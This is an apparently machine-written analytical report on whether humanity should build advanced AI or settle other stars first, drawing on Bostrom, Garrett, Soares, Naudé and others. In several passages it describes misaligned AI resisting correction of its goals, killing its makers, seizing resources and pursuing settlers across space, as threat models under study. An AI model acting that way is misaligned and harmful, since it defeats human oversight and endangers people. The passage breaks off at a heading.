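# Advanced AI or interstellar expansion first, and how the chance of meeting other intelligences bears on the order

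## The question and what is needed to follow it

Humanity may one day build artificial intelligence far more capable than itself and settle planets around other stars. Philosophers, astronomers and researchers who study the risk of human extinction disagree about which should come first. Their answers depend partly on how dangerous they think each step is and on whether they think other intelligences exist. A civilisation that spreads through the galaxy may meet others, and how it fares might then depend on whether it already has advanced AI.

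There are four orders to compare. People could settle other star systems first and turn to advanced AI afterwards, ideally once they have several independent settlements. They could instead build the AI first and expand as soon as it makes expansion possible. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI might fit a century of economic growth into a decade or less, making space development within two decades plausible. People could also build the AI and then deliberately wait, perhaps for a very long time, while they work out what they want from the stars and who gets to decide. Some philosophers call this a long reflection. Finally, the two could arrive together. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, expects AI to be a key tool in the engineering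 that space settlement needs, so large settlements may be impossible without extensive use of AI.

### Basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This excludes a chess computer, which is good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is too loosely joined to be a single intellect. In this report, "advanced AI" means AI at or near the level of superintelligence.

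Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be malicious. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.

That would be an existential catastrophe. An existential risk, as the same paper defines it, threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. The second half of the definition matters here because a humanity that survived but could never leave its home planet might count as having suffered such a catastrophe, and so might one that filled the galaxy with something worthless.

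Interstellar expansion is the lasting settlement of other star systems by people, their machines or both. Most serious proposals involve self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that use local material to build copies of themselves and send the copies on to other stars. If every probe makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation has over 130 billion probes, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way on the lower estimates. In principle, a single launch could therefore reach the whole galaxy, with travel time as the main limit.

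### Why the order might matter

Both steps are hard to reverse. An AI with a fixed goal judges every option by the goal it has now. Replacing that goal would usually make it less likely to be achieved, so the AI has reason to resist the change. Bostrom found this reassuring for a superintelligence that starts out friendly, since it would stay friendly. But if the first superintelligence starts out with the wrong goal, it might well be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to correct it.

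Expansion is hard to reverse for more physical reasons. An order to turn back cannot travel faster than light, and by the time it arrives the probe may have sent its copies elsewhere. Bostrom also worried that in a race to colonise, selection would favour replicators that put all their resources into launching more probes over those that put any into other pursuits, and that what people value may disappear as a result. Such a race could prove impossible to stop, and the only feasible remedy might be never to start it.

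Each step also changes the risks of the other. Bostrom lists self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly. If so, expansion could follow AI almost immediately, unless someone able to enforce a delay chose to wait. A misaligned AI would not wait. In Bostrom's example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth, and then increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Only a civilisation that has aligned its AI could therefore build AI first and then deliberately pause before expanding.

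If settlements were spread over many places, the others might survive a disaster that destroyed one. But there would also be many more places where someone could build dangerous AI, some of them too far away for anyone else to supervise.

### Which of two dangerous technologies first

The best-known general treatment of such choices is chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts from a principle of differential technological development. As Betz (2017) explains in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the principle is that societies should slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. Some technologies raise some risks and reduce others. When two dangerous technologies will probably both arrive eventually, Bostrom advises developing first the one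 that would reduce the danger of the other.

The original example pairs superintelligence with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things with atomic precision and might include tiny self-copying robots able to destroy the biosphere. A superintelligence could help build defences against such robots, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come first, since humanity would otherwise face the full danger of nanotechnology and then, if it survived, the full danger of superintelligence.

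Let *a* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe, and *b* the chance that nanotechnology does. With nanotechnology first, humanity survives both with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*). With superintelligence first, the probability is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b′*), where *b′* is the smaller risk from nanotechnology when a superintelligence can help. Because (1 − *a*) appears in both products, the comparison depends only on the risk from nanotechnology, which is lower with superintelligence first. That order is therefore better even if superintelligence is by far the more dangerous of the two.

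Interstellar expansion can take the place of nanotechnology in this comparison, with a risk *e* that falls to *e′* if superintelligence comes first. An aligned superintelligence could plausibly lower the risk of expansion by designing safer probes or helping to keep the peace between distant settlements. But people who favour early settlement believe that it would also lower the risk from AI, from *a* to some smaller *a′*. If so, no factor cancels, and AI first is safer only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *e′*) is greater than (1 − *e*)(1 − *a′*).

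Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI carries a risk of 20 per cent, and expansion a risk of 10 per cent that falls to 2 per cent if a superintelligence is available to help. AI first then gives a 78.4 per cent chance of surviving both. Expansion first gives 72 per cent if settlement does nothing about AI risk, and 81 per cent if settlement halves it. Expansion first becomes the safer order when settlement brings the AI risk below about 13 per cent. So the dispute is over how much settlements would protect against a misaligned AI, which the principle itself does not help to answer.

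Risk from AI might fall during a long period of expansion simply because researchers had more time to learn how to align it, in which case delaying AI without expanding would work just as well. But waiting also exposes a civilisation to other risks. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, describes a distinction that it credits to Bostrom. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as one remains exposed to it, while a step risk comes from making a particular transition. If settling the stars takes centuries, a civilisation that does so before developing advanced AI accumulates state risk the whole time and still faces the step risk of AI afterwards.

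Bostrom's rule also assumes that somebody can influence the order. He doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought that people could affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what sequence. The nanotechnology case has an exception, because nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, and anyone who thinks copying minds is the safest route to superintelligence might prefer to develop nanotechnology first. The arithmetic above also includes only one civilisation. If others exist, the risks of expanding and of staying at home both depend partly on them.

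### Other planets and other stars

Arguments about "going to space" often slide from the solar system to the stars without remark. The distances show why that is a mistake.

| Destination | Distance from Earth | Time for light to get there | Time for a spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | About 3 days (Apollo) |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months |
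| Neptune | About 4.5 billion km | About 4 hours | 12 years (Voyager 2) |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 40 trillion km | 4.2 years | About 75,000 years at Voyager 1's speed |
| Epsilon Eridani, a nearby star | 99 trillion km | 10.5 years | About 185,000 years at Voyager 1's speed |

If the average distance to Mars were one metre, Proxima Centauri would be nearly 180 kilometres away. Voyager 1, the most distant object people have launched, left Earth in 1977 and has travelled about one light-day. To reach Proxima Centauri in roughly 40 years, a ship would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, some 1,700 times Voyager's speed, and a ship carrying settlers would also have to slow down on arrival. Garrett thinks it conceivable that the first successful attempts to send something to that star will come before the end of the century, but has in mind miniature electronic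 payloads like those the Breakthrough Starshot programme has studied. They would carry instruments and perhaps some AI, but no people.

Garrett's argument slides between settling the solar system and spreading to other stars. He proposes a "multiplanetary" civilisation as a remedy for the danger of AI, and his conclusions make clear that this means a lasting presence within the solar system. But part of his evidence is that we see no civilisation spanning many stars or whole galaxies. A species could settle Mars, Ceres and the moons of Jupiter and still be invisible at that scale. On the opposite side of the debate, the philosopher Émile Torres, in the 2018 Nautilus magazine essay *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, pictures humanity hopping from Earth to Mars and then to planets around stars such as Epsilon Eridani, although the second hop is more than 400,000 times as long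 as the first.

Much depends on whether a writer means settling Mars or another star system. Mars is months away by spacecraft and minutes away by radio, so a misaligned AI that had taken over Earth could reach a colony there fairly easily. A colony at another star would have at least years of warning, though an AI able to build faster ships could still catch up with it. Distance also affects government, because Earth and Mars can exchange messages within an hour, whereas a reply from Epsilon Eridani would arrive 21 years after the question was sent. Settling Mars also barely changes the chance of meeting other intelligences.

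### Three ways of meeting another intelligence

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked where everybody is. The Fermi question, or Fermi paradox, is why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations when the universe is so old and has so many stars. Bostrom inferred from this that it cannot be common for life both to arise on Earth-like planets and to go on to colonise space in ways that present instruments would detect. At least one step between lifeless matter and a visibly spreading civilisation must be extremely improbable, and the economist Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter.

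The improbable step may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of self-copying molecules or of complex cells. Humanity would then have been lucky and would have few rivals. The step may instead lie ahead, in which case civilisations usually fail at about humanity's stage or a little later. Garrett suggests that AI is the cause. Bostrom thought that discovering independent life on another planet, even extinct life, would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy, so the improbable step would be more likely to lie ahead.

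If other intelligences do exist, humanity could encounter them by arrival. Either side might make the journey, and the travellers might well be machines, which cope better than living bodies with long voyages and harsh conditions. Arrival dominates discussions of defence because it is the only form of encounter in which one party can physically attack the other or take what it has. In 2002 Bostrom placed it in the distant future and left hostile aliens to later generations, arguing that nobody alive could do anything about them. People who want advanced AI as a defence disagree with this reasoning.

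Signals reach much further with much less effort. Astronomers already search for radio transmissions and laser pulses from other civilisations, and they could detect one without anyone having expanded. A message to a civilisation 1,000 light-years away could not get a reply in under 2,000 years. But even a one-way message might contain something consequential, such as instructions for building a machine, and the recipients would have to judge whether to follow them. Whether advanced AI would make that judgement safer is a separate question from whether it would win a war.

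Even without contact, people or an AI might reason about what other intelligences probably want and adjust their own conduct accordingly. In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the scale of the whole cosmos, and suggests that these may amount to norms that a new superintelligence ought to respect. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what alien minds and superintelligent AIs would want and how alike their thinking would be. If Bostrom is right, though, other intelligences matter to the design of AI before anyone has left the solar system, however far away those intelligences are.

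### Four positions

Some people would settle space before building advanced AI, so that no single failure can end humanity. Garrett comes closest to this view, although he writes about the solar system and also wants strict regulation of AI. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, defends settlement more generally and warns that sceptics could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

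Others would build AI first because humanity may need it against other civilisations. Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, expects that without superintelligence, humanity would eventually fall to an alien species or to an AI that aliens had built. He and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky say in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds, but they expect a rush to build them to destroy the benefits people hope for.

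A third group would delay expansion until somebody can govern it. Much of the reasoning comes from Torres, who draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* to argue that spreading through space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely, even if there are no aliens.

Bostrom's recent work represents the remaining position, that humanity should act as a newcomer among powers that may be far older when it builds its AI. He thinks there may be moral and self-interested reasons to create a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, and that it may be unwise to insist that human norms prevail at any cost.

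## The case for settling space before building advanced AI

Every self-sustaining human community is on Earth, so a catastrophe there could end humanity. Engineers would call the planet a single point of failure, and they usually guard against that by adding backups. People who want to settle space first think humanity should have several self-sustaining settlements elsewhere before anyone builds an AI that could cause human extinction.

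The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) sets out the argument in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* A catastrophe can wipe out humanity only if it reaches every pocket of people. The pockets are much less likely to all fall if they are independent, so that a disaster in one need not cause a disaster in another. Space settlement would make pockets independent, and so would make extinction, or the collapse of civilisation everywhere, much less likely.

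Suppose each settlement has a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in some period, independently of the others. The chance of losing everyone is 20 per cent with one settlement, 0.8 per cent with three and about 0.03 per cent with five. Now suppose half of each settlement's risk comes from something that would destroy all of them together. The chance of losing everyone then never falls below 10 per cent, however many settlements there are. Gottlieb therefore claims only that settling space removes the risk that settlements do not share. How well it would protect people from misaligned AI depends on how much of that risk the settlements share.

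The argument for settling space first is that colonies can save a civilisation only if they exist before disaster strikes. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper from an astronomical project that looks for the waste heat of large civilisations, gives one version of this argument. It accepts that a civilisation with a fixed chance of extinction per century must eventually die out, but argues that this applies only while the civilisation is able and inclined to destroy itself and all its colonies. Once it has reached a nearby star, neither a war between planets nor a disaster at its home star can wipe it out. If it builds a superintelligence before then, a single failure could still destroy the whole civilisation.

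### Garrett's argument, step by step

In a 2024 paper in Acta Astronautica, Garrett applies this reasoning to every civilisation in the galaxy. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI early in its history and superintelligence later.

AI then threatens its makers in two stages. Before it becomes superintelligent, rival groups use it as a weapon. Machines decide so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps to a nuclear war that would destroy the machines along with the people. Once AI is superintelligent, it would no longer need its makers and might treat their demand for energy and space as a nuisance. Garrett suggests that it could kill them with an engineered virus. Merging people with machines would probably not save them, because a machine would gain little from a fragile body that is hard to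 maintain.

Settlements would help because the danger is greatest when people and AI share the same limited space. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others might survive and learn from the failure. Researchers could also test more advanced AI at remote, isolated outposts so that a mistake would not kill everyone.

Garrett thinks few civilisations settle several planets, because AI matures faster than spaceflight. Progress in AI depends mostly on computation and data, and AI can in principle improve itself. Spaceflight has to overcome limits on energy and materials and keep people alive in harsh conditions. Superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or centuries. If AI outpaces spaceflight everywhere, almost every civilisation faces dangerous AI while it still lives on one planet, and typically survives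 only 100 to 200 years after it begins to communicate by radio.

Garrett recommends strict regulation of AI as well as faster settlement, but doubts that regulation will work. Countries have different priorities, some would bend the rules, and researchers work on AI almost everywhere. Without regulation, settlement would have to happen before advanced AI arrives, and Garrett expects AI to arrive first. Settling space first is at least coherent if, as *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) maintains, robotic industry in space needs only factory-level automation, not general AI.

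### One or two civilisations at a time

To compare this short lifetime with what astronomers observe, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are transmitting radio signals at any one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

R is the rate at which stars form in the galaxy, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the average number of planets in each such system where life could exist. Astronomers know these fairly well, and together they come to about 0.1 a year. The next three factors are the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises (fl), the fraction of those on which intelligence follows (fi), and the fraction of those on which an advanced technical civilisation develops (ft). Garrett adopts an optimistic value of 0.1 for the three together. L is the number of years for which a civilisation transmits. The result is

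N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

If a new civilisation appears in the galaxy about once a century and lasts between 100 and 200 years (L), then on average between one and two exist at any time (N). Humanity could easily be the only one now. Even if there were another, its stray radio signals would be faint, and large radio telescopes watch only a small part of the sky at once. It is therefore unsurprising that searches have found nothing.

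The calculation shows that short lifetimes are compatible with the silence, but so are many other combinations of numbers. Garrett acknowledges that biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the three biological and technical factors. If their product were a million times smaller, N would be 0.00000001 L, and the galaxy would contain an average of only 0.1 civilisations even if each lasted ten million years. The silence limits the combination of how often civilisations arise and how long they last, so it suggests short lifetimes only if one already believes that civilisations arise often.

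The figure for L also comes from Garrett's expectations about AI and spaceflight on Earth, not from observations of other civilisations. For it to hold across all of them, AI would have to destroy practically every civilisation that invents it, including any with a single government or a habitable planet nearby. This is because L is an average, and a few survivors can raise an average a great deal. If only one civilisation in a million escaped and transmitted for a billion years, L would rise by 1,000 years and N by ten.

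Garrett thinks all civilisations will probably misjudge the effects of AI badly. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a Centauri Dreams commentary on the paper, objects that calling this probable relies too much on a human outlook. The evidence comes from one civilisation, which has not yet built a superintelligence.

### Would a misaligned AI leave the sky silent?

A more damaging objection is that an unfriendly superintelligence cannot be the Great Filter, the disaster that stops civilisations from spreading, because the superintelligence should itself be visible. Robin Hanson made this point, and *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) develops it. A misaligned AI that takes over its planet and then spreads to other stars has passed the filter, even though its makers have not. If many civilisations had built such AIs, astronomers would see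 the results, or the AIs would already have wiped humanity out.

Lewis concludes more broadly that the more confident one is that the filter lies ahead of humanity, the less one should think that misaligned AI is the main danger, and vice versa. AI could still be dangerous. If intelligent life is extraordinarily rare, few civilizations have ever built an AI, so an empty sky is no evidence about how such projects usually end. Lewis allows that intelligence might have almost no chance of arising on any given planet, and then only a one in ten chance of surviving AI.

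Garrett himself raises part of the objection, noting that machines would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Centauri Dreams points out that astronomers' searches should also detect the activities of such machines.

AI might destroy a civilisation without leaving machines that spread through space, for instance by escalating a nuclear war that destroyed both the civilisation and its machines before any superintelligence existed. Dougan (2026), whose own candidate for the filter is falling population, suggests in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* that machines never become conscious and stop working once their makers are gone. But a self-replicating probe needs only a goal and the means to pursue it, and it is not clear why either would require consciousness. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion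 Filter* (2026) acknowledges that AI is dangerous but argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry would not send out at least some quiet probes. We might not notice such probes, but an AI that sought as much matter and energy as possible would be much harder to miss.

Whether the AI spreads also determines whether settlements offer any protection from it. An AI that kills its makers and leaves no signs we can detect probably stays at home or dies with them, so people elsewhere could survive, but an AI that expands can reach the settlements too. Garrett's remedy therefore suits local disasters, such as a war on Earth that machines escalate, and does much less against the kind of superintelligence that most worries people who study misaligned AI.

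### Musk, Hassabis and Mars

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised a version of this objection with Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, while visiting the SpaceX factory in 2012. According to Hassabis's account in *The Control Key*, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats.

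Gizmodo repeats a sharper version from the New York Times, in which Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there as well. Musk had not thought of this and reportedly had no answer. He invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. If AI is one more threat on the list, as in the first version, it is another reason to settle Mars, but Mars may be no help against AI that can follow the settlers.

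By October 2014 Musk had accepted the second point. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports him saying at a public event that Mars would not be a good escape from dangerous machines, because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space.

Musk, the best-known advocate of settling Mars, has since pursued advanced AI without waiting for a settlement. During his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk had wanted full control of it partly to help him raise $80 billion for colonising Mars, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that SpaceX has also acquired Musk's AI company, xAI.

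In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would concentrate on building a city on the Moon. He thought this was possible in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). He said that securing the future of civilisation comes first and the Moon is faster (Reuters, *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City*, 2026). That makes sense as protection against an asteroid strike on Earth, but the Moon is a worse refuge from AI than Mars because it is much closer to Earth.

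Musk has also proposed storing a copy of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case of a nuclear war, a natural disaster or a rogue superintelligence, according to Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*. An archive could help survivors shorten a dark age, but it would not prevent extinction.

### Would settlement end the "time of perils"?

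Philosophers have had a similar dispute about risk in general, over the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that existential risk is high today but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who used it for the period when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space to stay alive.

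In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the perils soon enough. Settlements would protect people well against natural disasters, because an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters make up less than a thousandth of the total risk by the estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six and the chance of a natural one at one in ten thousand. Most of the rest comes from human activity, with engineered diseases and misaligned AI among the largest threats. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few Martian colonists could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken control of all life on Earth.

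Thorstad also explains why the length of the dangerous period matters. Suppose that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century until it reaches safety and 0.1 per cent afterwards, and that an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If safety is two centuries away, the action is worth as much as 16 extra centuries of human life at their present value. If safety is ten centuries away, it is worth 2.8 centuries, and if fifty, a tenth of a century. The value falls because humanity is less likely to survive a longer dangerous period. With a 20 per cent risk each century, its chance of surviving fifty centuries is about one in 70,000.

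The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that space settlement is the only viable route to long-term survival. If nothing can travel faster than light, people spread over many light-years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe that starts elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this but replies that such a civilisation is many millennia away, too late to make the perilous period short.

The reply is weaker against settling space before building AI than against Thorstad's original target, the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. That claim requires a short period of danger followed by near-perfect safety, but settlement could be worthwhile without either. If humanity held back AI while it settled the stars, the risk in each century would also be lower than these figures assume, because AI accounts for much of it. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the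 period of danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every other risk. People who would build AI first are counting on something like this.

Rendall (2024) gives the most direct defence of settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Many settlements, perhaps most, would no doubt remain vulnerable, but humanity would survive if only a few of them did. Ord has argued that some risks, with misaligned AI a main example, are almost completely correlated between planets, so that if they strike one they will probably strike all. Rendall answers that an AI can spread by transmission only if somebody receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape such dangers, and might refuse all contact. Others might use their own superintelligence to help keep signals out, or give up modern technology altogether.

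This shows that the correlation need not be complete. But a settlement that stops listening also loses much of the benefit Garrett's argument expects from settlements, because it cannot learn from failures elsewhere and researchers on other planets cannot learn from its experiments. An isolated test bed has the same problem, since a report on what the AI did there has to travel through a channel that the AI might use.

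An AI also doesn't need anyone to receive it if it can send a spacecraft. A machine probe is easier to send than a ship full of settlers, so an AI can probably reach any place people can. It may have no reason to bother with a small, distant community, but if it wants all the matter and energy it can get, it has the same reason to take that community's planet as it had to take the Earth. A settlement that had given up modern technology might not detect the probe before it arrived.

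### What distance would protect

Gottlieb measures the separation between settlements by travel time, and expects settlements at other stars to be more independent than those on the Moon or Mars. Travel time depends on the traveller's technology as well as the distance, so the isolation of a refuge from AI depends on how long the AI would take to reach it.

Mars does badly on this measure. Today's rockets take months to get there, but a ship that could accelerate at 1 g for half the journey and brake at the same rate for the other half would cover the average distance in about three and a half days. The nearest stars are years away even at the speed of light.

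Light from the first signs of trouble would arrive before an attacking spacecraft. If a settlement is at distance *d* and the craft travels at speed *v*, the settlers get a warning time of *d*/*v* − *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. The table gives the warning time for three distances, leaving out the time needed to speed up and slow down.

| Location of settlement | Warning if the craft travels at 10% of light speed | At 50% | At 90% |
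|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years | 38 years | 4.2 years | Just under 6 months |
| Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light-years | 95 years | 10.5 years | 14 months |
| A star 100 light-years away | 900 years | 100 years | 11 years |

These are upper limits, because an AI that concealed its takeover could launch a craft before anyone outside noticed. Distance gives no warning of an attack by radio, since a harmful message travels as fast as any news of the danger. Settlers would have to decide in advance which signals to trust.

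A fast pursuer can catch settlers in much less time than the length of their head start. Suppose that settlers leave at a tenth of the speed of light and travel for 1,000 years before a misaligned AI takes over Earth. If the AI then sends craft after them at half the speed of light, it will close the 100-light-year gap in 250 years, even if the settlers never stop. Settlers would have to be billions of light-years away before the expansion of the universe carried them from Earth too fast for anything sent after them to ever arrive.

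Interstellar settlements would still be a much better refuge than Mars. They would survive a war confined to the solar system, and they would have years to respond to many disasters that would reach Mars in days. Gottlieb recognises misaligned AI as a plausible exception, and replies that nobody thought settlement could remove every risk. That is a fair defence of settlement in general, but it is less useful to someone who wants settlement first as protection against AI, because AI is the exception. To benefit from the years of warning, settlers would need defences that work against a superintelligence, and they might be unable to design those without a superintelligence of their own.

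## The case for building AI first as a defence against other civilisations

Settlers who could not hold off a misaligned AI from Earth without a superintelligence of their own would do no better against one that aliens had built. Some writers conclude that humanity needs superintelligence before it meets anyone else. Their argument has three premises:

- Other civilisations exist, and humanity will eventually meet at least one of them.
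- Some of those civilisations already have superintelligence, or will have it by then.
- A civilisation without superintelligence would lose to one that has it.

If all three are true, a humanity that never builds superintelligence will eventually lose control of its future. This could happen without a war if a stronger civilisation took the stars that people had hoped to settle and left them only what it chose to spare.

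### Soares's odds

Nate Soares put numbers on this argument in 2022, with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger. He imagines a humanity that never develops advanced AI and never greatly enhances its own intelligence. He finds this so implausible that he has to suppose we live in a simulation whose operators keep blocking both technologies. He then gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower humanity, a 30 per cent chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does so, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity keeps control of its part of the universe.

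The split between aliens and their AIs follows from Soares's guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He admits he has little argument for this figure. He thinks aligning AI is hard but not extremely hard, and that many species may be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for instance, would have no rivals to race against. He would have guessed a lower figure if humans, the only such species we can observe, did not seem so set on destroying themselves.

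Unlike Garrett, Soares expects most civilisations to survive AI, and where one does not, he expects its AI to keep expanding in its place. He therefore uses distance to explain why astronomers have seen no aliens, and puts the nearest more than 100 million light-years away.

Soares calls all these numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and they don't come from a quantitative model. They still help show which assumptions matter most to his conclusion.

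One reader thought Bensinger had moved too quickly from "no superintelligence" to "defeat". The reader argued that if the first meeting is some 500 million years away, as Robin Hanson has estimated, people have a very long time to prepare. Even in one million years, they could become a little more intelligent with each generation and reach the limits of technology without AI. Bensinger replied that people would reach the limits of what they can understand and build long before the limits of what is physically possible. A mind with a brain the size of Jupiter, he argued, could invent things that no human could. Even if both sides had the same number of craft, he would expect a superintelligence steering all its craft at once to crush human pilots.

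This is a good reason to expect the superintelligence to have a large advantage. It is less clear that the advantage would overcome defences that people had spent millions of years preparing.

### Losing to aliens or to a misaligned AI

Soares thinks some defeats would be worse than others. He expects the best future if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, a much worse one if unenhanced humans run things alone, and a still worse one if a random alien species takes over. He thinks the worst of the four would be a future run by the kind of misaligned AI that humanity is likely to build. His "vague intuition" is that a great deal of value is lost at each step.

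He ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution would have shaped them, as it shaped us. Humans came to care about strangers partly because our ancestors depended on people outside their families and could not calculate exactly what each favour was worth. Some aliens may have a similar history, but an AI trained to perform well at chosen tasks does not, so its goals are less likely to overlap with ours.

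Soares also doubts that a misaligned AI would be conscious. He is about 90 per cent confident that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would have any experiences. To show how something could be powerful without thinking or feeling, he imagines a time machine that tries a random sequence of actions and resets the world unless the result is full of paperclips. The machine would reliably produce paperclips and even seem to defend itself. He leans towards thinking that few advanced alien species are conscious either, but he is much less sure about them.

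For the future in which humanity never builds superintelligence, he gave rough odds for seven outcomes, which convert into the percentages below.

| Outcome for the part of the universe humanity could have reached | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of its potential value is achieved | 3% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with flourishing human civilisations | 15% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 21% |
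| Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 15% |
| The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 42% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 3% |
| About as bad as physically possible | Close to 0 |

The top two rows add up to 18 per cent. Soares gives unenhanced humans about an 82 per cent chance of reaching an outcome in those rows if nobody overpowers them, but he thinks they keep control only a fifth of the time. Futures where they keep control therefore account for about 16 of the 18 percentage points. Aliens and their AIs contribute almost nothing to the best outcomes, but aliens make a moderately good future fairly likely.

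Superintelligence would change these odds mainly by making humanity an equal. Soares does not expect serious fighting between aliens and a humanity with aligned superintelligence. Both sides would have the most advanced technology that physics allows, neither could easily destroy a civilisation spread across many galaxies, and each would gain more from trade than from a long war. He suspects that many aliens would trade only grudgingly, and would have killed us if we had been weaker.

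### Naudé's case for speed

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) reaches a more urgent conclusion, starting from the assumption that Earth is not special. If AI here will improve itself to superintelligence, and perhaps spread through the galaxy millions of years later, the same has probably happened elsewhere. Some civilisations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced civilisation that humanity meets will therefore probably be an AI, and solving the alignment problem on Earth would do nothing to align it.

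He gives two reasons to expect such an AI to be dangerous. The first is that neither side could be sure of the other's intentions or of how quickly its technology would grow, and in his game-theoretic models the best move is then to strike first. The second is that the universe has finite resources, so even a peaceful civilisation might colonise its neighbourhood to keep a hostile one from getting there first.

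Naudé recommends speeding up AI development because people may need AI to detect and resist alien civilisations. He argues that restricting it could therefore eventually prove fatal. He also wants economic growth to continue until humanity has the wealth, energy and technology to build an aligned superintelligence and expand into the galaxy. He compares a civilisation that stalls before then to Easter Island, which lost the ability to build ocean-going canoes and collapsed. He adds that growth may depend on AI where populations are shrinking.

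Finally, he recommends putting more effort into the Fermi question, whose answer would show how serious the threat from alien AI is and whether the Great Filter lies ahead. Meanwhile, he suggests that humanity keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile. A civilisation that grows as fast as it can to spread through the galaxy will have trouble hiding that plan. Naudé also accepts that AI might be the Great Filter, in which case speeding it up would be about the worst thing people could do. An answer to the Fermi question could help people decide whether to speed up AI, but Naudé would have them start before they have that answer.

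Naudé has doubts about the threat. Fear of rivals and hunger for resources are products of human evolution, and superintelligent AIs might prefer to cooperate or to avoid each other. They might explore the galaxy with instruments we cannot imagine and make whatever they need at home, and so have no reason to conquer anyone. He presents the whole argument as a thought experiment. His later opinion article in Daily Maverick, *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024), omits these doubts and argues that halting AI could leave humanity defenceless.

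### Encounters that could come sooner

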